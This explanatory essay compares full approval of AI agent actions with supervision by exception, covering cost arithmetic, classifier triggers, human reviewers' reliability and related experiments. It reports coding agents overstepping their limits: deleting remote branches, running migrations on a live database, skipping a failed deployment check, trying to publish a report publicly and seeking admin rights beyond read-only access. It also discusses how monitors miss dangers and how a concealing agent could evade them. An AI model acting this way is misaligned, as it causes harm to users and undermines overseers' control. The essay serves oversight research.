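# Monitoring a powerful agent by exception: oversight cost, safety guarantees and the risk from unflagged actions

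## Supervising every action and supervising by exception

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Whoever uses an agent has to decide how closely to watch it. Under *full supervision*, the system holds every action until a reviewer approves it. Under *supervision by exception*, actions run without review unless a rule flags them. This takes far less labour and causes far less delay than full supervision, but some harmful actions run before anyone has looked at them.

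Suppose a company has a coding agent maintain its web service. In an afternoon the agent might read fifty files, edit a dozen, run the tests, install a package, push the new code to a shared repository and deploy it to the servers that customers use. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, and the harmful ones look much like the rest. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from a log that Anthropic's engineers keep of misbehaviour by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent once misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. Another time it tried to run migrations, which change the structure of a database, on a database in live use. The article also describes a deployment that failed a preliminary check, after which the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

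A *dangerous action* is one that a careful, fully informed reviewer would reject as harmful, whatever the agent's motive. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take such an action: excessive zeal, an honest mistake, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a goal of the agent's own. The same command can be safe or dangerous depending on the context. For example, pushing code to the company's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one would leak it. Because the definition assumes an ideal reviewer, a real one can approve a dangerous action by mistake.

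The *reviewer* in practice is the person, or the system standing in for one, who approves or rejects an action. The *trigger* is the rule or classifier that decides which actions to flag. (A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, here "allow" and "flag".)

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. File reads and searches run immediately because they cannot change anything. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because version control keeps the earlier text. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August auto mode would replace step-by-step approval as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The company still advises users to review high-stakes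 changes to production systems themselves, so one deployment can use both arrangements.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access to files and the network, and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Instead, a second agent, Auto-review, checked them, approving 713 and denying 7.

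Here the sandbox boundary is the trigger and Auto-review is the reviewer. From the user's point of view, though, the boundary and Auto-review together form one trigger, and the user is the reviewer. Both readings are legitimate, but they classify some errors differently. A dangerous action that Auto-review wrongly approves is a reviewer's error on the first reading and a missed flag on the second. A dangerous action inside the sandbox is a missed flag on both, and Trębacz and colleagues state explicitly that Auto-review never sees it.

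### From the factory to the cockpit

Supervising by exception comes from factory management. In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Taylor (1911) described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials each one because he believes this keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor recommended the "exception principle" instead. An assistant first goes over condensed reports and marks every departure from past averages or standards, whether unusually good or unusually bad, so the manager needs only a few minutes to see how things stand. Taylor's manager still received a summary of everything, so he had a chance to notice something the assistant had failed to mark, which a reviewer who gets only the flagged actions does not have.

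Aviation researchers later distinguished two ways of supervising a machine. Under *management by consent*, the machine proposes a step and waits for approval. The Airbus A320 of around 1990, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under *management by exception*, the machine acts unless someone stops it. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, place consent at level 5 and exception at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. Although the levels are adjacent, when the operator is inattentive the machine waits under consent and goes ahead under exception.

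Experiments with drones have not shown that either management by consent or management by exception is generally better. Cummings and Mitchell summarise two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues, in which one operator controlled up to four drones. Management by consent had significant advantages over manual control, while the results for management by exception were mixed. In Cummings and Mitchell's own simulator, an operator supervised four armed drones attacking a list of targets. At the highest level of automation, the drones armed and fired by themselves, but the operator had up to 30 seconds before each step to veto it.

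*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full account of that experiment, reports that management by exception did best on several measures, including how long drones waited for attention. Its summary adds that operators in this condition destroyed more targets they should have spared. That finding deserves little weight, because the 12 participants, three at each level of automation, made eight such errors in total, and the statistical test found no difference between the levels. None of the four conditions was management by consent proper, so the experiment does not show whether management by consent or management by exception is safer.

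The drone operators also received notice before every critical action, which the supervisor of a coding agent does not. Supervision by exception, as coding agents use it, amounts to management by consent for the few actions that the trigger flags. The supervisor gets no notice of the other actions and no chance to veto them.

### Blocking, escalating and reviewing afterwards

Blocking an action, escalating it and reviewing it afterwards differ in whose time they take and in whether they can still prevent the harm.

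A system can block an action, meaning refuse to run it, without involving a person. Claude Code mostly works this way. It returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry without needing anyone's attention.

To *escalate* is to pause a flagged action and send it to a reviewer. Claude Code asks the user what to do after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and it ends the process if no user is present. Sometimes it asks sooner. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. After the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user a question in the other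 three.

A review after the action is too late to stop it, but can lead to repairs or a better trigger next time. Its value depends on whether the damage can be undone. Version control makes a bad edit easy to reverse, for example, but nobody can recall a password that has reached a public website. An *audit* is a review of this kind whose purpose is to estimate, from a sample of unflagged actions, how much danger the trigger misses.

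Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar distinction in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, using different terms. They define "control" as measures that work before or during an action to prevent failure. "Oversight" happens after the event or at the level of policy, and often serves to detect and remedy failures. By these definitions, blocking and escalating are control, and an audit is oversight. They add that oversight can prevent harm only through some control. An audit that uncovers a leak of customer data won't prevent the next leak unless somebody changes the trigger or the agent's permissions.

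### Counting what gets through

Four rates are enough for the basic accounting. The *base rate*, p, is the share of all actions that are dangerous. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of dangerous actions that the trigger does not flag. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of harmless actions that the trigger flags. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of reviewed dangerous actions that the reviewer rejects.

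Out of N actions, Np are dangerous. The trigger misses Npm of them, and these run with nobody looking. The other Np(1 − m) reach a reviewer, who wrongly approves Np(1 − m)(1 − c). Adding the two losses gives the total number of dangerous actions let through:

Npm + Np(1 − m)(1 − c) = Np[1 − (1 − m)c]

Full supervision is the special case in which the trigger flags every action, so m = 0 and f = 1. The total is then Np(1 − c), which is zero only if the reviewer never errs.

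*Residual risk* is the expected harm from dangerous actions that run without a flag. It equals Npm multiplied by the average harm of these missed actions, which may differ from the average for dangerous actions in general. It leaves out the harm from actions that a reviewer saw and wrongly approved. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review stopped 90.2% of one set of synthetic attacks and allowed most of the rest because they were not serious enough. If an agent were hiding its intentions, the worst actions could instead be among those missed.

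The reviewer's workload follows from the same rates. The trigger flags Np(1 − m) dangerous actions and N(1 − p)f harmless ones.

Suppose the company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, 100 of them dangerous, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each action. Full supervision then takes 30 million seconds, or about 8,333 hours. At 160 working hours a month, that requires about 52 full-time reviewers. If the company instead installs a trigger with m = 10% and f = 1%, and escalates every flag, the trigger flags 90 of the dangerous actions and lets the other 10 run unflagged. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions, which brings the total to 10,089. Reviewing these takes about 84 hours, roughly half of one person's month.

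| In one month | Full supervision | Supervision by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a reviewer sees | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 100 | 90 |
| Reviewer hours | 8,333 | 84 |
| Dangerous actions that run unflagged | 0 | 10 |
| Total let through if c = 100% | 0 | 10 |
| Total let through if c = 90% | 10 | 19 |
| Total let through if c = 50% | 50 | 55 |

Only one flag in 112 is a real danger, although the trigger correctly classifies 99% of harmless actions and 90% of dangerous ones. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are dangerous actions to catch. The reviewer's workload therefore depends almost wholly on the false-alarm rate, f. Cutting f to 0.5% would reduce the review time from 84 hours to about 42. Cutting the miss rate, m, to 5% would add just five flags and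 halve the number of dangerous actions that nobody sees.

The lower rows of the table show how much safety the company gives up. Supervision by exception lets through Npmc more dangerous actions than full supervision does, or 10c in this example. The difference is 10 with a perfect reviewer but 5 with one who catches half of the dangerous actions, because that reviewer would have approved half of the unflagged dangerous actions anyway. The comparison assumes that c is the same in both arrangements, but someone who reads a million actions a month may be less alert than someone who reads ten thousand.

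These rates are roughly realistic. Anthropic found that Claude Code's classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. At those rates, the example's trigger would flag about 4,083 actions, which would take 34 hours to review, and leave 17 dangerous actions unflagged. In a later test on planted commands, the classifier missed 11%, close to the example's 10%. In OpenAI's snapshot, fewer than 1 in 100 of the actions that reached Auto-review were denied, which is comparable to the example's false-alarm rate, though a denial doesn't prove that the action was dangerous.

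Each input to this arithmetic is open to question. Reviewers may not catch the dangerous actions they see, since the human testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them. The values of m and f depend on how the trigger is set, because making it more sensitive lowers m and raises f. The figure of 10 missed dangerous actions is the hardest to check, because a company that finds 90 dangerous actions among its flags would find the same 90 whether the trigger had missed 10 others or 200.

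## What supervising every action guarantees and what it costs

Full supervision prevents all harm from an agent's actions if the system holds each action before it runs, the reviewer recognises every dangerous one, there is time to decide, and rejecting an action at that point still averts the harm. If any of these conditions fails, harm can occur even though a reviewer ruled on every request, so an unerring reviewer is not enough on its own.

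### Where the guarantee breaks down

Some approval steps do not hold individual actions for review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of a plan and later of a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code). Neither checkpoint holds the commands Devin runs in between. Reading the finished code does not make up for this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code.

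Whether a human supervisor has time to decide depends on the task. A coding agent can usually wait for an answer, but a car heading for a pedestrian cannot. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) note in *Trial without Error* that human intervention is impossible in tasks that are fast by nature. Other tasks, such as computer games, can be slowed down, but the agent may then learn too slowly to be useful.

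Even a timely rejection cannot prevent harm that is already unavoidable. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just before it happens would prevent it. Losing a point in Pong, a table-tennis video game, is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) built two simple tasks that differ in how quickly the agent can stop. In both, a simulated puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, and its top speed is 0.025 units per step. In the first task, the puck can change its speed by up to 0.025 per step, so it can always stop in one step. In the second, the limit is 0.002, so a puck at full speed needs 13 steps to stop. A supervisor who vetoes the last move before the boundary can therefore save the first puck, but would have to intervene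 about a dozen steps earlier to save the second at full speed.

A coding agent can create the same problem by setting up a task that later runs by itself. Suppose a reviewer approves a scheduled job that deletes old files every midnight. The reviewer gets no further request on the night the job deletes the wrong files. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls reviews "misplaced checkpoints" when they come before the wrong step, or after the damage is practically irreversible.

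### Harm built from harmless steps

Recognising a danger can require knowing what the agent did earlier. In one test case from *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026), a company's agent has to complete a quarterly review of a loyalty programme for a marketing partner. It opens the loyalty dashboard, selects the top repeat buyers, exports some fields, summarises them and fills in the partner's form. Its last action is to submit the form, which by then combines details that identify individual customers with their purchase histories. Company policy forbids sending that combination to a partner. The same action would be harmless if the form contained only aggregate figures.

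Cong and colleagues wrote 100 workflows of this kind and paired each with a harmless one that ended in the same action. A language model that saw only the final action and the policy detected 9% of the violations. The same model detected 96% when it also had the earlier steps and the relevant records, and used them to work out what data the agent had gathered, where the data was going and who had approved it. It also cleared 94% of the harmless workflows. Four other models gave similar results. A rule-based check that read the earlier steps without reconstructing the situation left 92% of the violations in place, so having the history was not enough by itself.

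The 9% figure partly reflects the study's design, since Cong and colleagues wrote the cases so that the last step looks innocent. It doesn't show how common such harm is. But in four weeks of records from a real marketing agent, reconstructing the situation raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points compared with judging the action alone.

A leak can also be split across several agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading data from a sensitive source and another later writing it into a message or form, though neither is malicious. A reviewer who follows just one of them sees only the read or only the write.

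A careful, fully informed reviewer would reject the loyalty form, so submitting it counts as a dangerous action. A real reviewer whose screen shows only "submit form" will almost certainly approve it. The guarantee therefore requires the reviewer to follow the whole workflow, which takes longer than reading one request. Software can do this cheaply. Cong and colleagues' automated audit cost about $0.0028 per action, or $2,800 a month for the example company's million actions, with a median delay of 0.43 seconds. But it missed 4% of the violations in the test, so it does not restore the guarantee.

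### The Atari experiment

In an early experiment with three Atari video games, Saunders and colleagues measured how safe full supervision was and how much human labour it required. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn reward. Such an agent normally has to try an action, or a similar one, to learn that it is disastrous. The researchers wanted the agents to learn each game without any catastrophes, meaning actions that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances.

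They chose catastrophes that a person could recognise and avert at the last moment. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level.

Two of the researchers served as the human overseer, who watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold to minimise missed catastrophes, accepting more false alarms. For the next 12 to 24 hours, the Blocker reviewed every action in the human's place, with the game at normal speed.

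Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervision prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it only reduced deaths, from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophic actions without blocking them. Those agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting such actions only when the researchers turned off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. A long safe record therefore did not justify removing the Blocker while the agent was still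 learning.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. In the game, a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker did not classify this unfamiliar position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

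The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels for the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so much of the failure came from the overseers' errors.

Without intending to fool anyone, the agent found a gap that millions of earlier frames had not revealed, by trying many things at random and repeating whatever earned points. Blocking worked better when the danger was simple. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even with an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

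### The labour needed to find a danger

The overseer in this experiment had to watch until the Blocker had enough examples to learn from. Saunders and colleagues express the time this takes, C, as a product:

C = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

A label is the overseer's judgement of one observation, as catastrophic or not. To collect a given number of catastrophes, the overseer must also label all the harmless observations that come between them. In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes:

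0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio was this low because a new agent blunders constantly. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this safe, the calculation would have been:

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days

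That is 110 days of watching round the clock, or nearly 17 months at 160 working hours a month, to teach a classifier one very simple rule.

The middle term of the formula is 1/p, where p is the base rate, so the time spent per danger seen is the time per label divided by p. If the agent becomes twice as safe, p halves and this time doubles. The same arithmetic applies to the example company.

| | Time per observation | Observations per danger | Time per danger seen | Time for 120 dangers |
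|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 s | 166 | 2.2 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, mostly safe agent | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 22 hours | 2,667 hours |
| Example company | 30 s | 10,000 | 83 hours | 10,000 hours |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every danger. At the company, a reviewer who catches only half of them needs 167 hours for each danger found, and real reviewers miss many. As the agent improves, full supervision becomes less necessary, but each remaining danger takes longer to find because the reviewer must approve more harmless actions before reaching it.

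The formula also assumes that the dangers will occur while someone is watching. In Space Invaders, once the overseer began blocking its actions, the agent stayed to the left of the left-hand barrier, where it received no penalties. The overseer therefore saw no examples of it shooting the other two barriers, and would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect them. The researchers solved this by starting some rounds with the agent in the centre or on the right.

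An agent may encounter some dangers only after long exploration. Saunders and colleagues considered the game Montezuma's Revenge, counting a fall from any ledge as a catastrophe. An agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. The researchers concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments without new techniques.

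### Waiting, interruptions and parallel agents

The labour formula covers only the time a person spends judging. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents sharing one person's attention, with separate penalties for the delay to each task, the interruption caused by each question and the time needed to answer it. The model concerns requests for clarification, but requests for approval also delay tasks, interrupt the person and take time to answer.

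The delay depends on how often the agent acts. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected records of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and Codex. On average, a user request led to 10.8 tool calls, or individual actions, and took 4.3 minutes. A reviewer already at the screen who spent 30 seconds on each call would add 5.4 minutes, more than doubling the total.

But users are often away from the screen. The median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one gap in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. If each approval took 1.4 minutes, the average request would take another 15 minutes. This may overstate the typical delay, because the gaps include time spent thinking of and typing a new instruction. The delay would also vary widely, because half of all requests involved two tool calls or fewer and a few involved more than a hundred.

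Many developers fill such waiting time by running other agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users and found that running three sessions at once was most common. Full supervision would remove the benefit of the third session. On Zhu and colleagues' averages, an agent works for about 24 seconds per action. If each action then takes 30 seconds to review, one agent occupies its reviewer for 30 of every 54 seconds. Two agents would need slightly more time than one reviewer has, so a third would only lengthen the queue of actions awaiting review.

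The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had trouble keeping up even without approving everything. They overlooked agents that had stalled or needed input, and lost track of which session was working on what. Long and colleagues then built a dashboard and tested it with 16 developers. It raised the rate at which they completed tasks by 63%, but they did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents. Better displays can show reviewers where to look without helping them judge the work any faster. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, likewise described his reviewing speed as the "natural bottleneck".

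A reviewer can spend more time recovering from an interruption than making the decision it was for. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues, which found that developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when they were fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes when they were working on architecture or security. If approval requests are equally disruptive, a 30-second decision in the middle of other work requires at least 10 minutes of recovery, 20 times as long as the decision itself. Requests that arrive every minute leave no time to recover, so supervising becomes the reviewer's whole job.

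Agents may still save their users effort overall. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. The respondents were volunteers reporting their impressions, not a representative sample, and most were not approving every action.

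### Attempts to reduce the labour

Making dangers more frequent during labelling can shorten the time a person has to watch. Xu and colleagues withheld the penalty for hitting an obstacle, so that their simulated agents did not quickly learn to avoid it, and sometimes started them close to it. Labelling took three to five hours per task, at about 0.1 seconds a label. This is harmless in a simulator, but making an agent more reckless on a live database to collect examples would be too dangerous.

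Xu and colleagues also addressed harm that a last-moment veto cannot prevent. Before each action, their program uses a learned model of the environment to predict the next several steps, and it intervenes if the predicted path leads to a catastrophe. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both puck tasks, whereas the blocking method of Saunders and colleagues worked only for the puck that could stop at once. The program has to predict far enough ahead, which requires some prior understanding of the task. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) instead gives the human supervisor a forecast of the agent's path. In driving and robot simulations, this reduced how much monitoring and how many demonstrations the agent needed.

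Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) automated some interventions in *UniIntervene* by training a program to notice when a robot arm has stopped making progress and steer it back to a promising position. Across five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the share of steps in which a person had to steer fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the robot's success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Deng and colleagues argue that people doing this kind of training spend most of their effort helping robots that are stuck rather than stopping robots that are about to do damage.

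Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found the same pattern in a study of eight people supervising simulated robots. People tended to step in after progress had stalled, and their corrections were often far from ideal. A learning method that treats the corrections as hints about what to explore, not as examples to copy, cut human effort by almost 30% on real robots. A successor to the Blocker trained to imitate ordinary interventions would learn to flag delays as well as dangers, because many of those interventions would mark slow work.

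These savings come from settings where people intervene often. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a person was steering in about one step in three before the improvement and one in seven after it, whereas the trained Pong agent had one catastrophe in 100,000 observations. The steering figures leave out the time people spent watching for when to correct the robot. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a program decides when to intervene and makes the correction, but a person can still take over as a safety backstop.

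To reduce the time spent watching, Saunders and colleagues suggested that the overseer could stop watching while the agent is far from any danger and return when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. They required that whatever decides when to call the overseer back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

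## How reliable the human reviewer is

Sending an action to a reviewer makes it safe only if the reviewer recognises the danger. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, people rejected about one in seven dangerous commands that a coding agent asked permission to run.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

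The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier, which replaces the user's review of such commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
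| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier also seem to have been harder for people to recognise, though the 5.2% is a rough figure based on six cases. If these testers had also checked every command the classifier allowed, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

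People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been a different group who clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, as at the example company, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

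Users' settings are better evidence that prompts wear people down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Many allowed any Python command, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so those users had given up full supervision without replacing it with a trigger for review.

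### What the experiment measures

The testers had less to lose than a developer on a real project, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It isn't clear which effect was larger. The experiment measures habitual clicking, or how people respond to one bad command among dozens of routine ones while doing other work. A reviewer who sees a few cases a day, with the background to each, and has no other job might do far better.

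A comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

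The sample contained only sessions that a safety system had flagged, so these are not rates for all sessions. Suppose the system had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. There would then be 6.3 flagged sessions with serious harm per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Users also chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each.

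Little research has tested how reliably people review the actions of AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight of AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The closest evidence on careful review by professionals comes from hospitals, airport security and aviation.

### Tiredness and rare dangers

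People who watch for infrequent signals detect fewer of them over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50.

In the classic vigilance experiments, the signal soon disappeared, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An approval prompt does too, but people still miss rare things even when they are in plain view.

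People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of bags did.

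Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty of them showed a cancer, but they were spread out enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the radiologists' cases. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in a single session, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

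Besides the difference in prevalence, the clinic condition was real work and the other was obviously a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced the observed effect. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Detection can fall much further when a target is rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection declined with the logarithm of a target's frequency. Players of a game searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 27% of these 30 items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection depended on how rare each kind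 of item was, even though illegal items as a group were more common. At the example company, 0.01% of actions are dangerous, and any one kind of dangerous action is rarer than that.

Several explanations for why people miss rare targets have some support. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that observers sometimes get into the habit of pressing "absent" and respond too quickly. A reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless commands could easily press "approve" again out of the same habit.

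Another explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), earlier research has consistently found that rarity mostly changes the threshold for saying "yes" and has less effect on the ability to tell targets from other things. If that holds for approval prompts, a reviewer could catch more dangerous actions by becoming more suspicious, but would also reject more harmless ones.

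The effect depends on feedback, so it is uncertain how strongly it applies to people who review agents. Caruso and colleagues report that in some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Reviewers of agents seldom get a clear verdict. But they may feel confirmed when they approve a command and nothing goes wrong, which happens thousands of times for each real danger.

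### Approving what a machine proposes

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Automating most of a job leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice at the work but has to handle the hardest and rarest cases. Bainbridge concluded that such operators need more training than they did before automation.

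Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice.

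*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) directly tested approval by experts. In the study, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent instructions during each flight, and the pilots had to decide whether to accept the automated systems' proposed responses. Every scenario contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object or intervene.

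Some conflicts lay in the instruction itself. An earlier paper, Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), gives the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In the others, the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out incorrectly. Pilots often failed to notice either kind, especially under time pressure. They were worst at noticing faulty executions, above all when the automation did more than they expected.

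Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft look at particular instruments to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they overlook changes they had no reason to look for. In some aircraft, for instance, choosing a different runway makes the flight computer delete the altitude limits the crew entered earlier, and pilots often don't notice. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

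Coding agents also do more than the user asked. In a case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but the classifier stopped it. The command would have provided access to the billing data, so a person who checked only for that would have missed the excess permissions.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who still strongly preferred automation that waits for their consent, mostly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Time pressure also made the pilots in the simulator worse at spotting conflicts, so pilots were more willing to give up approval when it protected them less.

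### When reviewing fewer actions catches more

If reviewing everything makes people less attentive, supervision by exception could let fewer dangerous actions through, even though the trigger misses some. The catch rate then needs two values. Let c_all be the catch rate when the reviewer sees every action, and c_flag the catch rate when the reviewer sees only flagged ones. Out of Np dangerous actions, the two arrangements let through:

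Full supervision: Np(1 − c_all)

Supervision by exception: Np[1 − (1 − m)c_flag]

The second number is smaller when

(1 − m)c_flag > c_all

The left side is the share of all dangerous actions that the trigger flags and the reviewer then rejects. Dividing both sides by (1 − m) gives the catch rate that a reviewer of flagged actions has to exceed. For the example company, where m = 10%, the values are:

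| Catch rate when reviewing everything | Dangerous actions let through, out of 100 | Catch rate on flagged actions that does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5.6% |
| 13.6% | 86.4 | 15.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 55.6% |
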